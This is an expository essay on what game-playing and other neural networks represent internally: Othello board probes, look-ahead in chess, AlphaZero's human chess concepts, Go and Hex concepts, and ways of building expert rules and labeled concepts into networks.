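### Editing the board inside an Othello network

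In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more enemy discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict legal next moves. Its input was only lists of squares such as "C5," without the board or the rules. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. The researchers also picked one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it from training, and tested on games with all four. The error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network can't simply have memorized games.

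The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 percent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer misclassified as few as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained network.

For the causal test, Li and colleagues picked a disc and changed the activations until the probe reported the opposite color, then let the network finish its computation. If the network used this inner board, its predictions should now be the legal moves of the edited position. They nearly were, with 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. These boards are a hard test because they can't have appeared in training.

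A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's, which is the opposite-corners pattern that no straight line can separate. With the labels "mine," "theirs" and "empty," linear probes were right on up to 99.6 percent of squares. Editing also became simpler, since adding a multiple of the concept vector to the activations was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors against 2.72.

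The concept had looked complicated only because the researchers had tested for it using the labels "black" and "white." Those are the obvious terms for a person looking at a board, but "mine" and "theirs" are more useful to a network that has to find the next player's legal moves. A teacher's vocabulary and a learner's representation can evidently cover the same facts but divide them up differently.

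Most of this has held up. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested the idea on several kinds of language model, and *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) reports that the finding held there too. Chawla and colleagues also trained networks on two versions of Othello at once, with different rules for what happens to trapped discs. Concept vectors from one version could be used to edit the board in the other almost as well as that version's own vectors. Garg's recheck found a weakness in the first linear probes. Recording who placed each disc, without ever flipping any, gives the right color or "empty" for 80 percent of squares, compared with 74 percent for a linear black-and-white probe. Li and colleagues had already judged those probes poor, so this does little to weaken their main claim. The "mine" and "theirs" probe recovered more than nine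 tenths of the distance between floor and ceiling.

A network can apparently hold an accurate inner board without basing everything else it learns on it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then works out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that late in a game, the network often has the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how such models extrapolate from a small amount of new information, and found that the Othello models relied more on which moves were legal than on the board itself.

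An edit could also change the output just by disrupting the computation, so a good causal test needs its own control. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) includes one for a network that predicts taxi routes. The researchers subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection and added the vector for another. The network then chose the correct move from the new location 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent with vectors for random intersections.

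### Future moves inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network with the program's search switched off. They asked whether the network represents future moves or only recognizes patterns on the current board.

In one of their puzzles, White wins by giving up a knight on g6. A black pawn has to take it, and White then mates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should matter to the choice of g6, although the rook isn't there yet. This network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so the team could test squares one at a time, with a method called activation patching:

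1. Make a slightly altered copy of the position, for instance by adding or removing one piece, so that the winning move no longer works.
2. Run the network on the copy and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), have fallen, where *p* is the probability the network gives that move.

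The team did this for 22,500 puzzles. In one of the middle layers, replacing the square where the player's *next* move would land cut the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square itself, the largest effect from any other square averaged only 0.55. A probe also identified the landing square of that future move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network.

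The researchers then traced how the transformer passes information between squares, which it does through numbers called attention weights. One component has 4,096 of these weights, and the researchers zeroed only the one that links the future move's square to the first move's square. This lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a far smaller effect.

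Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because those were the most likely to involve look-ahead. These puzzles don't represent chess as a whole, so the results show that the network sometimes looks ahead, but not how often.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed the effect further, to the player's third and fourth moves, where it became faint. The effect also varied widely with the type of position. Probes could also read the opponent's replies from the activations, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear direct effect. Either the network holds this information without using it, or it uses it in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect.

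The most important correction is that the network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. Jenner's tests gave much the same results on these puzzles as on solved ones, so the look-ahead was working. Most of the lost solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

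Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe play too strongly. They measured safety with terms from Stockfish's old formula, then shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions in held-out puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, and shifts in random directions helped much less. The same change also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had solved before, so the original weight on threats had helped in some cases.

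## Do networks that taught themselves hold human concepts?

A network that has learned to sort photographs labeled "dog" and "cat" may well have formed the concept of a snout. That would be weak evidence that networks arrive at human concepts on their own, because people took the photographs and chose the labels. Language models have the same problem, since they learn from text that people wrote. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess only by playing against itself, so it can't have picked up a concept from human players.

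McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero's network for a million steps, saved copies along the way, and probed them for about 200 concepts. Of these, 93 came from the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written formula, which score features such as mobility, king safety and threats, and give knights extra points for outposts. The team programmed another 116, mostly more specific concepts, such as forks, where one piece attacks two more valuable ones at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its own king.

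The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block ends in 16,384 activations. For every concept, block and saved copy of the network, the team trained a separate linear probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. They made each probe rely on a small number of activations so that it had less room to memorize. This makes a high score more convincing, but a probe this limited may also score low on a concept the network does hold.

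The scores run from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). For concepts with numerical values, the score is *r*², the share of the variation between positions that the probe accounts for. Probes for Stockfish's total score started very low and passed 0.75 by the tenth block in copies trained for at least 64,000 steps. This isn't very surprising by itself, because Stockfish's formula and AlphaZero's network both estimate who is winning and would agree about many positions even if they had nothing else in common.

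More specific concepts provide stronger evidence. Probes detected with high accuracy whether a player could capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent was threatening mate in one move, although the network was not trained to identify either. Many concepts were hard to read from an untrained network, so training must have made them easier to read. A second training run gave much the same results.

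Most concepts became clearer over roughly the first ten blocks. This fits the network's design, in which each layer combines information only from neighboring squares, so it takes several blocks to connect a bishop with a piece at the far end of its diagonal. The team also looked for recurring patterns in the activations without using labels, and found one in the first block that marked diagonal moves of only up to three squares.

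### What AlphaZero learned first

Many of the probes scored poorly until about 32,000 steps into training and then improved quickly. To find out which concepts went with the network's own judgment, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its evaluation *v* from human concepts:

*v̂* = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ + *b*)

Each *c* is the value of a concept in a position, and the function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The size of a weight *w* shows how strongly that concept is associated with the evaluation. When the team used only piece counts, the weights settled after 128,000 steps close to the textbook values, in which a rook is worth five pawns and a queen nine.

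They then used six broader concepts from Stockfish. The weights for material and space (safe squares in the center behind a player's lines) were clearly different from zero after 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility took more than 8,000 steps to become so, and grew substantially only from 32,000 onward. The sixth concept, imbalance, covers, for example, having two bishops against a bishop and a knight. Its weight ended near zero.

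Human beginners also learn the values of the pieces first, but this order could easily follow from the game, so it doesn't mean that AlphaZero learned in a human way. The input shows directly which pieces are on the board, and an extra queen helps even a very weak player. An exposed king matters much less when the opponent doesn't know how to attack it.

Kramnik studied games between successive versions of the network before he had seen any of these results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 of their games, and he thought the older version evaluated material only crudely. The 64,000-step version won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik attributed this mainly to king safety, because the older version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. By 128,000 steps, the network was better at telling which attacks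 would work, so it could sometimes accept a sacrificed piece, defend and win. His account, which he can't have fitted to the measured weights, matches them well.

He also had the impression that the network learned tactics (short sequences of forcing moves) before quieter, long-term play. To check this, the team had successive versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The version from 64,000 steps was 365 Elo ahead of its predecessor in the tactical games and 343 ahead in the quiet ones. For the next pair of versions, the leads were 152 and 123 Elo.

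McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, and it may be weaker than that. Quiet openings produce more draws, which shrink any Elo lead. Without the draws, the newer version did better in the quiet games than in the tactical ones. In the second pair, it won 91 percent of the decisive quiet games and 81 percent of the decisive tactical ones.

### Five centuries of openings

Chess databases also allow a comparison with how human play developed. White has 20 possible first moves. The entropy of a player's choices, −Σ*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, measures how widely the probabilities *p*ᵢ are spread over those moves. An entropy of *H* bits corresponds to an equal choice among 2^*H* moves.

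| First moves | Entropy (bits) | Same spread as an equal choice among |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 moves |
| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 moves |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 moves |
| Top human games, late 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 moves |

AlphaZero at first chose its opening moves at random, then narrowed its choices. In the earliest recorded games, people nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and only later did they take other first moves seriously. But the two histories aren't very comparable. The database of human games has just 135 from before 1800 and mostly leaves out beginners, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its own beginner stage. AlphaZero's training also added some random moves for variety, so even poor first moves kept some chance of being played.

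The network found the standard openings quickly. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four common replies to the king's pawn rose from 20 to 80 percent. By then it had learned the rough value of the pieces, and mobility was starting to matter in its evaluation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed these concepts to recognize a good opening.

Similar concepts did not always lead to the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies to White's third move. Two of four training runs gave about 90 percent to the Berlin Defense, which brings out a knight, and the other two gave 86 and 89 percent to a pawn move. For many years grandmasters considered the Berlin slightly worse until Kramnik championed it. Many now think the two replies are equally good, and the split between training runs fits that view.

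### Concepts that AlphaZero's probes missed

Many of the reconstructions were incomplete. Probes did poorly at counting a player's pawns on the same color of square as their bishop, which is the main factor in a "bad bishop." They couldn't read a few concepts at all. The method may partly explain why most of the difficult concepts involved pawns. A position can have up to 16 pawns, and a probe that relies on few activations may not be able to track them all. The network may also have no need for the count.

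The probe scores for threats, imbalance and Stockfish's measure of material rose in the early blocks and fell in the later ones. The network may use this information for something else and then discard it, or it may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The result for threats is especially hard to interpret, because Stockfish's threat score also depends on how much weight Stockfish gives each threat. A low probe score could mean that the network doesn't detect threats or that it weights them differently.

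McGrath and colleagues found a pattern among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe favored White much more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often partway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search continues until such an exchange is over, so its formula can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop mid-exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The human-written concept fitted badly here because it was designed for a different kind of search.

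Most of the unlabeled patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained. Some could be ideas that people lack, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for such ideas.

### The words of Go teachers

Stockfish's concepts are a programmer's version of what experts know. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used the experts' own words instead. Tomlin, He and Klein collected 10,000 games of Go in which volunteers had commented on the moves to help weaker players. The games on full-size boards have about 458,000 comments, with a median length of 14 words. They picked the 30 most common Go terms and trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain each term.

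They tested one network that had learned to imitate human players from 228,000 games and another, ELF OpenGo, that had learned by playing against itself, much like AlphaGo Zero. Each score below is the probability that, given one random position whose comment contains the term and one whose comment doesn't, a probe ranks the first higher. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-taught network |
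|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | empty space surrounded by one color | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | requiring an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |

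The self-taught network did slightly better on most terms, and the two networks' scores correlated at 0.97 across all the words. A network apparently doesn't need human games to represent much of what Go teachers talk about. But some words are easy to predict for uninteresting reasons. "Fuseki," which scored about 0.85, means the opening, so a probe can predict it from how empty the board is. The ordinary word "opponents," which Tomlin and colleagues included as a control, scored 0.89 in the self-taught network. Still, Go terms as a group were clearly more predictable than control words.

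Several of the scores are probably low because commentators often don't mention things everyone involved can see, such as an eye or an atari. Chess masters likewise rarely mention small clusters of pieces. For cuts, eyes, ladders (a kind of running capture) and walls, Tomlin and colleagues also wrote programs that check the board directly. Probes on the self-taught network scored 0.98 on average when predicting these programs' results, and 0.70 when predicting the words in the comments.

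Probes detected the simple board patterns best in early layers and the commentators' terms best in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues infer that the terms describe more abstract ideas, which the network must build from simpler ones.

### Hex and the concepts that don't pay

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. Beginners soon learn the bridge, two stones of one color with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues looked for nine such concepts in a program of AlphaZero's type.

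Lovering and colleagues combined probes with tests of play. They made 100 boards for each concept. On the boards for concepts like the bridge, a player who used the concept correctly would win and one who didn't would lose. By the end of training, the program could use all the concepts that help a player connect. The researchers acknowledge that a program could pass these tests without a separate concept of a bridge, by detecting that the opponent is about to complete a chain and stopping it.

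The program did less well with "dead" cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. Probes detected these less reliably than most other concepts, and in a quarter of the tests, the fully trained program still played moves that could make no difference to the game. This is probably because training rewarded it only for winning, and a wasted move doesn't change the result once the game is decided. The concept is useful to people because it leaves them fewer moves to think about. Self-play seems to produce the human concepts that help win games, but not necessarily those that mainly save effort.

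The Hex study also suggests how a network learns a concept. The program, using search, began to pass the tests before probes detected the concepts more accurately in its network. Search apparently found the right moves first, and the network then learned the concepts as it was trained to predict the moves search would choose.

Like the Go study, this one found that how well probes detect a concept depends on the layer. Lovering and colleagues tested each concept in positions where using it would win at once and in positions where it would only help later. Probes detected the immediately useful version best in the last layers and the long-term version best in the middle ones. The last layers produce the network's move, which may be why concepts that affect the next move are easier to detect there.

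Stockfish's network learned from scores that other chess programs gave to positions, so it is not self-taught in the way AlphaZero is. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared its evaluations with those of the old hand-written formula. In a later summary, they report that the network puts more emphasis on dynamic concepts, which in chess usually means short-lived ones such as threats. It also evaluates king safety differently from the formula. A network can evidently represent something people would call king safety and still rate the safety of particular kings differently than people do.

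### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at about grandmaster level without search. In their view, its early layers represent chess much as people do, its deeper layers move toward "alien" representations, and even the human concepts it has depend on memorized patterns. This network didn't teach itself either, since it learned to imitate a much stronger chess program.

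The team probed four of the network's 18 layers for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts. The best probes reached about 85 percent accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

To test for memorization, they used Chess960, a version of chess that starts with the back-row pieces shuffled, which makes memorized openings useless. Strong players labeled 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the best of three types of probe after training on ordinary chess.

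| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Control of the center | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10 to 20 percent, but their figures are mostly smaller. Across 18 comparisons, covering three types of probe and six concepts, the drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 points and average 7.6. Only four reach 10 points. As percentages of the original scores, the drops range from 2 to 15.

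The best probes were still right more than 70 percent of the time on Chess960, so most of what they had learned carried over. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because different people chose and labeled the two sets of positions. Human experts also do worse on unfamiliar arrangements, as masters did on Gobet and Simon's mirrored boards. That was a memory test, but the masters' lower scores don't mean they lacked chess concepts.

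Lomasov and colleagues also point out that several probes trained only on Chess960 did worse on it than probes trained on ordinary chess. They suspect that the network interprets Chess960 positions less well. A simpler explanation is that the probes had only 240 positions to learn from, each with 1,024 activations even if the probe reads only one part of the network's input.

The fall in accuracy with depth also has several possible explanations. A transformer of this kind keeps separate activations for each of the 79 items in its input, which include the squares of the board and the move it is judging. Two of the three types of probe read only the activations for the move. The network might well store information about an outpost in the activations for the squares involved, which these probes don't read.

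The third type reads all 79 items but first adds them together, using one weight per item, so it loses much of the information about which feature belongs to which square. It scored only 57 to 67 percent even on ordinary chess, so its low scores on deeper layers are hard to interpret.

A concept that a linear probe can't detect may still be present in another form, as the board was in the Othello networks. Probe scores for material and threats also fell in AlphaZero's later blocks, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether the information was lost or had changed form. Lomasov and colleagues report no scores for the raw board or for an untrained network. The early layers of their network are close to the raw input, so part of the 85 percent may reflect where the pieces are.

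These results seem to conflict with those from Go, where probes read experts' terms best from later layers. The kind of concept may explain much of the difference. Go teachers were commenting on particular moves, so their terms tend to concern what matters for choosing a move, which happens in the last layers. The six chess concepts are mostly visible patterns or long-term plans. Visible patterns also peaked early in Go, and long-term concepts peaked in the middle layers in Hex.

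The Go probes also read activations for the whole board, not just for one move. The chess transformer only has to output a judgment of that move at the end, so it can drop anything that no longer affects the answer. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. The chess results are good evidence that these concepts become harder to read linearly at one place in the network, but weak evidence that the network stops using them.

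### A network that learned from people

Monroe and colleagues used the transformer design that had strengthened Leela to build Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. Maia-3 learned from fast online games between people, and its input includes both players' ratings, so it can predict different moves for a beginner and a master. On about 884,000 test positions, it predicted the move the person played 57.1 percent of the time. The previous best was 55.9 percent, from a system that had more than four times as many weights and also used search.

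Maia-3's accuracy at predicting players' moves could hardly get close to 100 percent, since the same player may choose different moves in the same position. For weak and average players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50 percent because they are so inconsistent. The largest gains over earlier systems came with very strong players, who are more consistent but have more complicated reasons for their moves.

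Monroe and colleagues then looked for features in two of Maia-3's layers without using labels. They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which learns to predict the output of part of a layer from its input. Because the network keeps separate activations for each square, they could see which positions activated a feature and which squares were responsible. Many features matched tactical ideas such as forks and pins. One marked an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, and another marked squares from which a knight could give check.

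Other features were closer to a master's chunks than to the entries in a chess dictionary. One responded to weak squares in the opening, but only on b3, b6, f3 and f6, and another marked a good square for a knight in one family of openings. The team tried to describe the first 20 features from one layer and could find no meaning for two of them. They based the descriptions on the positions that activate each feature most, and didn't test whether changing a feature changes the predicted move in the expected way.

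Maia-3 may have learned its concepts of forks and pins from the game itself, from the people it was trained to imitate, or from both. Monroe and colleagues also trained a Leela network of the same design on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself. They didn't use the transcoder to look for features in that network, but doing so would help show which of Maia-3's concepts a network can learn without human games.

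## Can rules, labels and corrections from experts be built into a network?

Maia-3 learned human knowledge from moves, without verbal explanations. Experts can also formalize some of what they know before training by writing rules, labeling concepts in the examples, or marking what a network should ignore. Unlike the old chess formulas, a network can still revise this knowledge as it learns.

### Rules as starting weights

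In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, described a program called KBANN that turns if-then rules into the starting weights of a network. Take the rule "if a friendly pawn guards a square and no enemy pawn can ever attack it, the square is an outpost." This has the form "if A and not B, then C." KBANN creates a unit for C, which computes a single number, and connects it to A and B. A condition that must be true gets a weight of +4 and one that must be false gets −4. The unit also has a threshold of (*P* − ½) × 4, where *P* is the number of conditions that must be true. Here *P* is 1, so the threshold is 2. The unit subtracts the threshold from the weighted sum and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

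*C* = 1/(1 + e^(−(4*A* − 4*B* − 2)))

| Pawn guards the square (*A*) | Enemy pawn can attack it (*B*) | 4*A* − 4*B* − 2 | Output *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.002 |

A unit's output is high only when its rule applies. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each its own unit, because a shared unit might respond to a few conditions from one rule and a few from another. It then connects any units in neighboring layers that the rules left unconnected, using weights near zero. Training on examples adjusts all the weights, so the network can learn things the experts didn't mention.

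Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes. A colleague took the rules from the biology literature, but they were so strict that they matched none of the promoters in a set of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. Yet a network that started from these rules needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80. An ordinary network needed more than 50. With very few examples, starting from the rules lowered the error rate by about 20 percentage points.

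The advantage shrank as the number of training examples increased. On a second DNA task with about 2,400 examples, the ordinary network ended up two points ahead. The rules for that task were sparse, and they may also have kept the network built from them close to a suboptimal solution.

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) turned trained networks back into rules, by grouping connections with similar weights, to see how training had changed the original rules. One of the biologists' rules had required the exact letters CTTGAC at a certain site. A revised rule for the same site accepted any three of five letters, which makes biological sense because no letter is present at its usual place in every promoter. The network had also learned to ignore a group of rules about how the DNA twists, and two other programs for revising rules made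 little or no use of them either. The revised rules classified new sequences about as well as the network did, so a biologist could use them to correct the original theory.

Wrong rules can damage a network's performance. Adding one irrelevant condition for every two in the promoter rules did little harm, but reversing 30 percent of the conditions made the network worse than one that started without rules. In an artificial puzzle, replacing a single necessary condition with a useless one left the network unable to fit even its training examples, although a network with random starting weights learned the same puzzle from about half of all possible cases. Based on the promoter tests, Towell and Shavlik still advise including any rule or condition that might be useful and leaving out only what is definitely false, because including too much did less harm than including too little.

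KBANN's rules also can't contain variables. A chess teacher can use the word "outpost" for any suitable square, but KBANN would need a separate copy of the outpost rule for d5, e5 and every other square. Its rules would be tied to particular squares, much as a master's chunks are.

### Slopes from expert games

Knowing which features matter can help a learner, even without a rule that states a conclusion. In *Learning to Play the Game of Chess*, Thrun tried to supply this kind of knowledge in NeuroChess, a program from the mid-1990s with two networks. Thrun trained the first on 120,000 expert games to predict the position after one more move by each side. The second learned to evaluate positions from the results of games. Its target for a final position was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For any earlier position, the target was 0.98 times the network's own evaluation of the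 position after one more move by each side.

This is a slow way to learn, because a single game doesn't show which features caused the result. Suppose a knight attacks the king and queen at once and the queen is lost. The network has no way to tell at first whether the trouble was the knight or, say, some weak pawns, and may need to see many such forks to find out. Thrun used the first network to narrow this down. If *V* is the evaluation, *M* is the first network's prediction and *s* is the list of features describing a position, then the evaluation should change with the current features at about this rate:

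∂*V*/∂*s*ₜ ≈ 0.98 × ∂*V*/∂*s*ₜ₊₂ × ∂*M*/∂*s*ₜ

For example, suppose the first network predicts that an attack on the queen will lead to the loss of six units of material, and the evaluation rises by 0.1 per unit. Ignoring other effects, the target slope for "queen attacked" is 0.98 × 0.1 × (−6), or about −0.59. If the number of weak pawns makes no difference to the prediction, its target slope is zero. NeuroChess trained its evaluation to match these slopes as well as the target values.

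Thrun compared versions with and without the slopes in 2,400 games each against GNU-Chess, a free program with a hand-written formula, with both sides searching to the same depth. The version with slopes won 316 games and the other won 239. The version with slopes was behind after 500 games, with 13 wins to 35, but it won 101 of the last 400 games while the other won 49. The slopes seem to have helped, though both versions were weak players. When GNU-Chess searched twice as deep, they won only 11 and 3 games, respectively.

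NeuroChess also often brought its queen to the center in the first few moves, which chess teachers advise against. Thrun traced this to the expert games that supplied many of its training positions. Grandmasters usually put a queen in the center only when she is safe there, so in their games a central queen is correlated with winning. More self-play fixed the problem but made training much slower.

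NeuroChess got some of its verbal knowledge through its input, which described each position by 175 hand-designed features supplied by the chess programmer Hans Berliner. Thrun writes that the program would have played much worse without these features.

### Naming the steps between input and answer

Experts often can't write a rule for recognizing something but can still point it out. A radiologist can mark the bone spurs in a set of x-rays without defining a bone spur in terms of pixels. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used such labels to train networks that have two parts. The first part, *g*, turns the input *x* into a score for each named concept. The second part, *f*, predicts the answer *y* from these scores alone. The second part does much the same job as Deep Blue's formula, but the first learns to detect its concepts from labeled examples, whereas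 programmers wrote the tests that detected Deep Blue's features.

When both parts train together, the loss is:

*L* = *L*_answer(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* Σⱼ *L*_concept(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

The first term penalizes wrong answers. The second penalizes each concept score *g*ⱼ(*x*) that differs from the expert's label *c*ⱼ, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. If *λ* were zero, the network would be an ordinary one with a narrow middle layer that isn't trained to match the experts' concepts.

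Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays. The bottleneck network graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists also rate, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Using named concepts did not reduce accuracy here, as the typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 for the bottleneck network and 0.441 for an ordinary one. One version of the bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

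The ordinary network had not learned these concepts as clearly by itself. Linear probes on it predicted the radiologists' ratings with a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck's scores. AlphaZero learned many human concepts without being taught them, but a medical network with far less data may need to be taught.

The design also lets an expert correct a single case. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that score, and the second part recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing scores with the true ratings from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A radiologist would sometimes make mistakes, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

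Corrections only help if the second part of the network uses the scores as the expert means them. When *λ* was set too low on the x-rays, replacing the scores with the true ratings made the grades slightly less accurate, evidently because the network used the scores differently from the expert.

### Scores that carry more than their label

Researchers now call this kind of problem leakage. A concept score leaks if it carries information about the answer that the expert's label doesn't. For example, if the label only records whether a bird has black wings, a network can output 0.91 for black-winged crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. Both scores count as "yes," so its concept accuracy is perfect, but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a network for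 recognizing men whose score for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team.

Soon after the original design appeared, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gave one of the first warnings. It used maps of which pixels affected each score, and found that a network can predict a concept accurately while relying on unrelated parts of the image. The simplest remedy is to round every score to "yes" or "no" before the second part receives it, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses as a "hard" bottleneck. Rounding removes the extra information hidden in the exact scores, but the answer can then depend only on what the named concepts express.

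How much accuracy is lost this way depends on how complete the experts' list of concepts is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two networks on a task with 200 bird species and only 22 labeled concepts. One was designed to leak very little and identified the right species 47.6 percent of the time. The other had 500 extra unlabeled activations and was right 73.3 percent of the time. Both detected the 22 concepts about equally well, so those concepts evidently left out much of what distinguishes one species from another.

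Extra activations usually make a network ignore corrections, because it can get the answer without the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding to the loss the error the network makes when the true labels replace all its concept scores. The network then has to use the labels as far as they help and the other activations for the rest. With this term, the leaky network responded well to corrections and weighed the concepts much as the low-leakage network did. For a typical species, the two networks shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs, about the same as two low-leakage networks trained from different starting weights. Without the extra term, they shared only 2.0.

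Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, as long as the unnamed information stays separate from the part an expert overwrites. Leakage does mean that a user who reads the concept scores no longer sees everything behind the answer, which is the usual objection to it. But a radiologist's own explanation is often incomplete too, and a strict bottleneck avoids the problem only by giving up whatever the experts failed to name. Allowing some leakage seems more realistic for knowledge transfer, because the network can use the experts' concepts where they exist and learn the rest from examples.

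Measures of leakage need careful interpretation. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested theirs mainly on synthetic data, where the true amount of leakage is easier to control. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. The original bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored about 0.1. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

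Labeling thousands of images is expensive, so some newer bottlenecks don't use expert labels. A language model proposes concepts for the task, and a second model, trained on pictures with captions, scores how well each concept fits each image. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these networks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones, and that they need concepts that can be put into words and a model that works well in the specialty.

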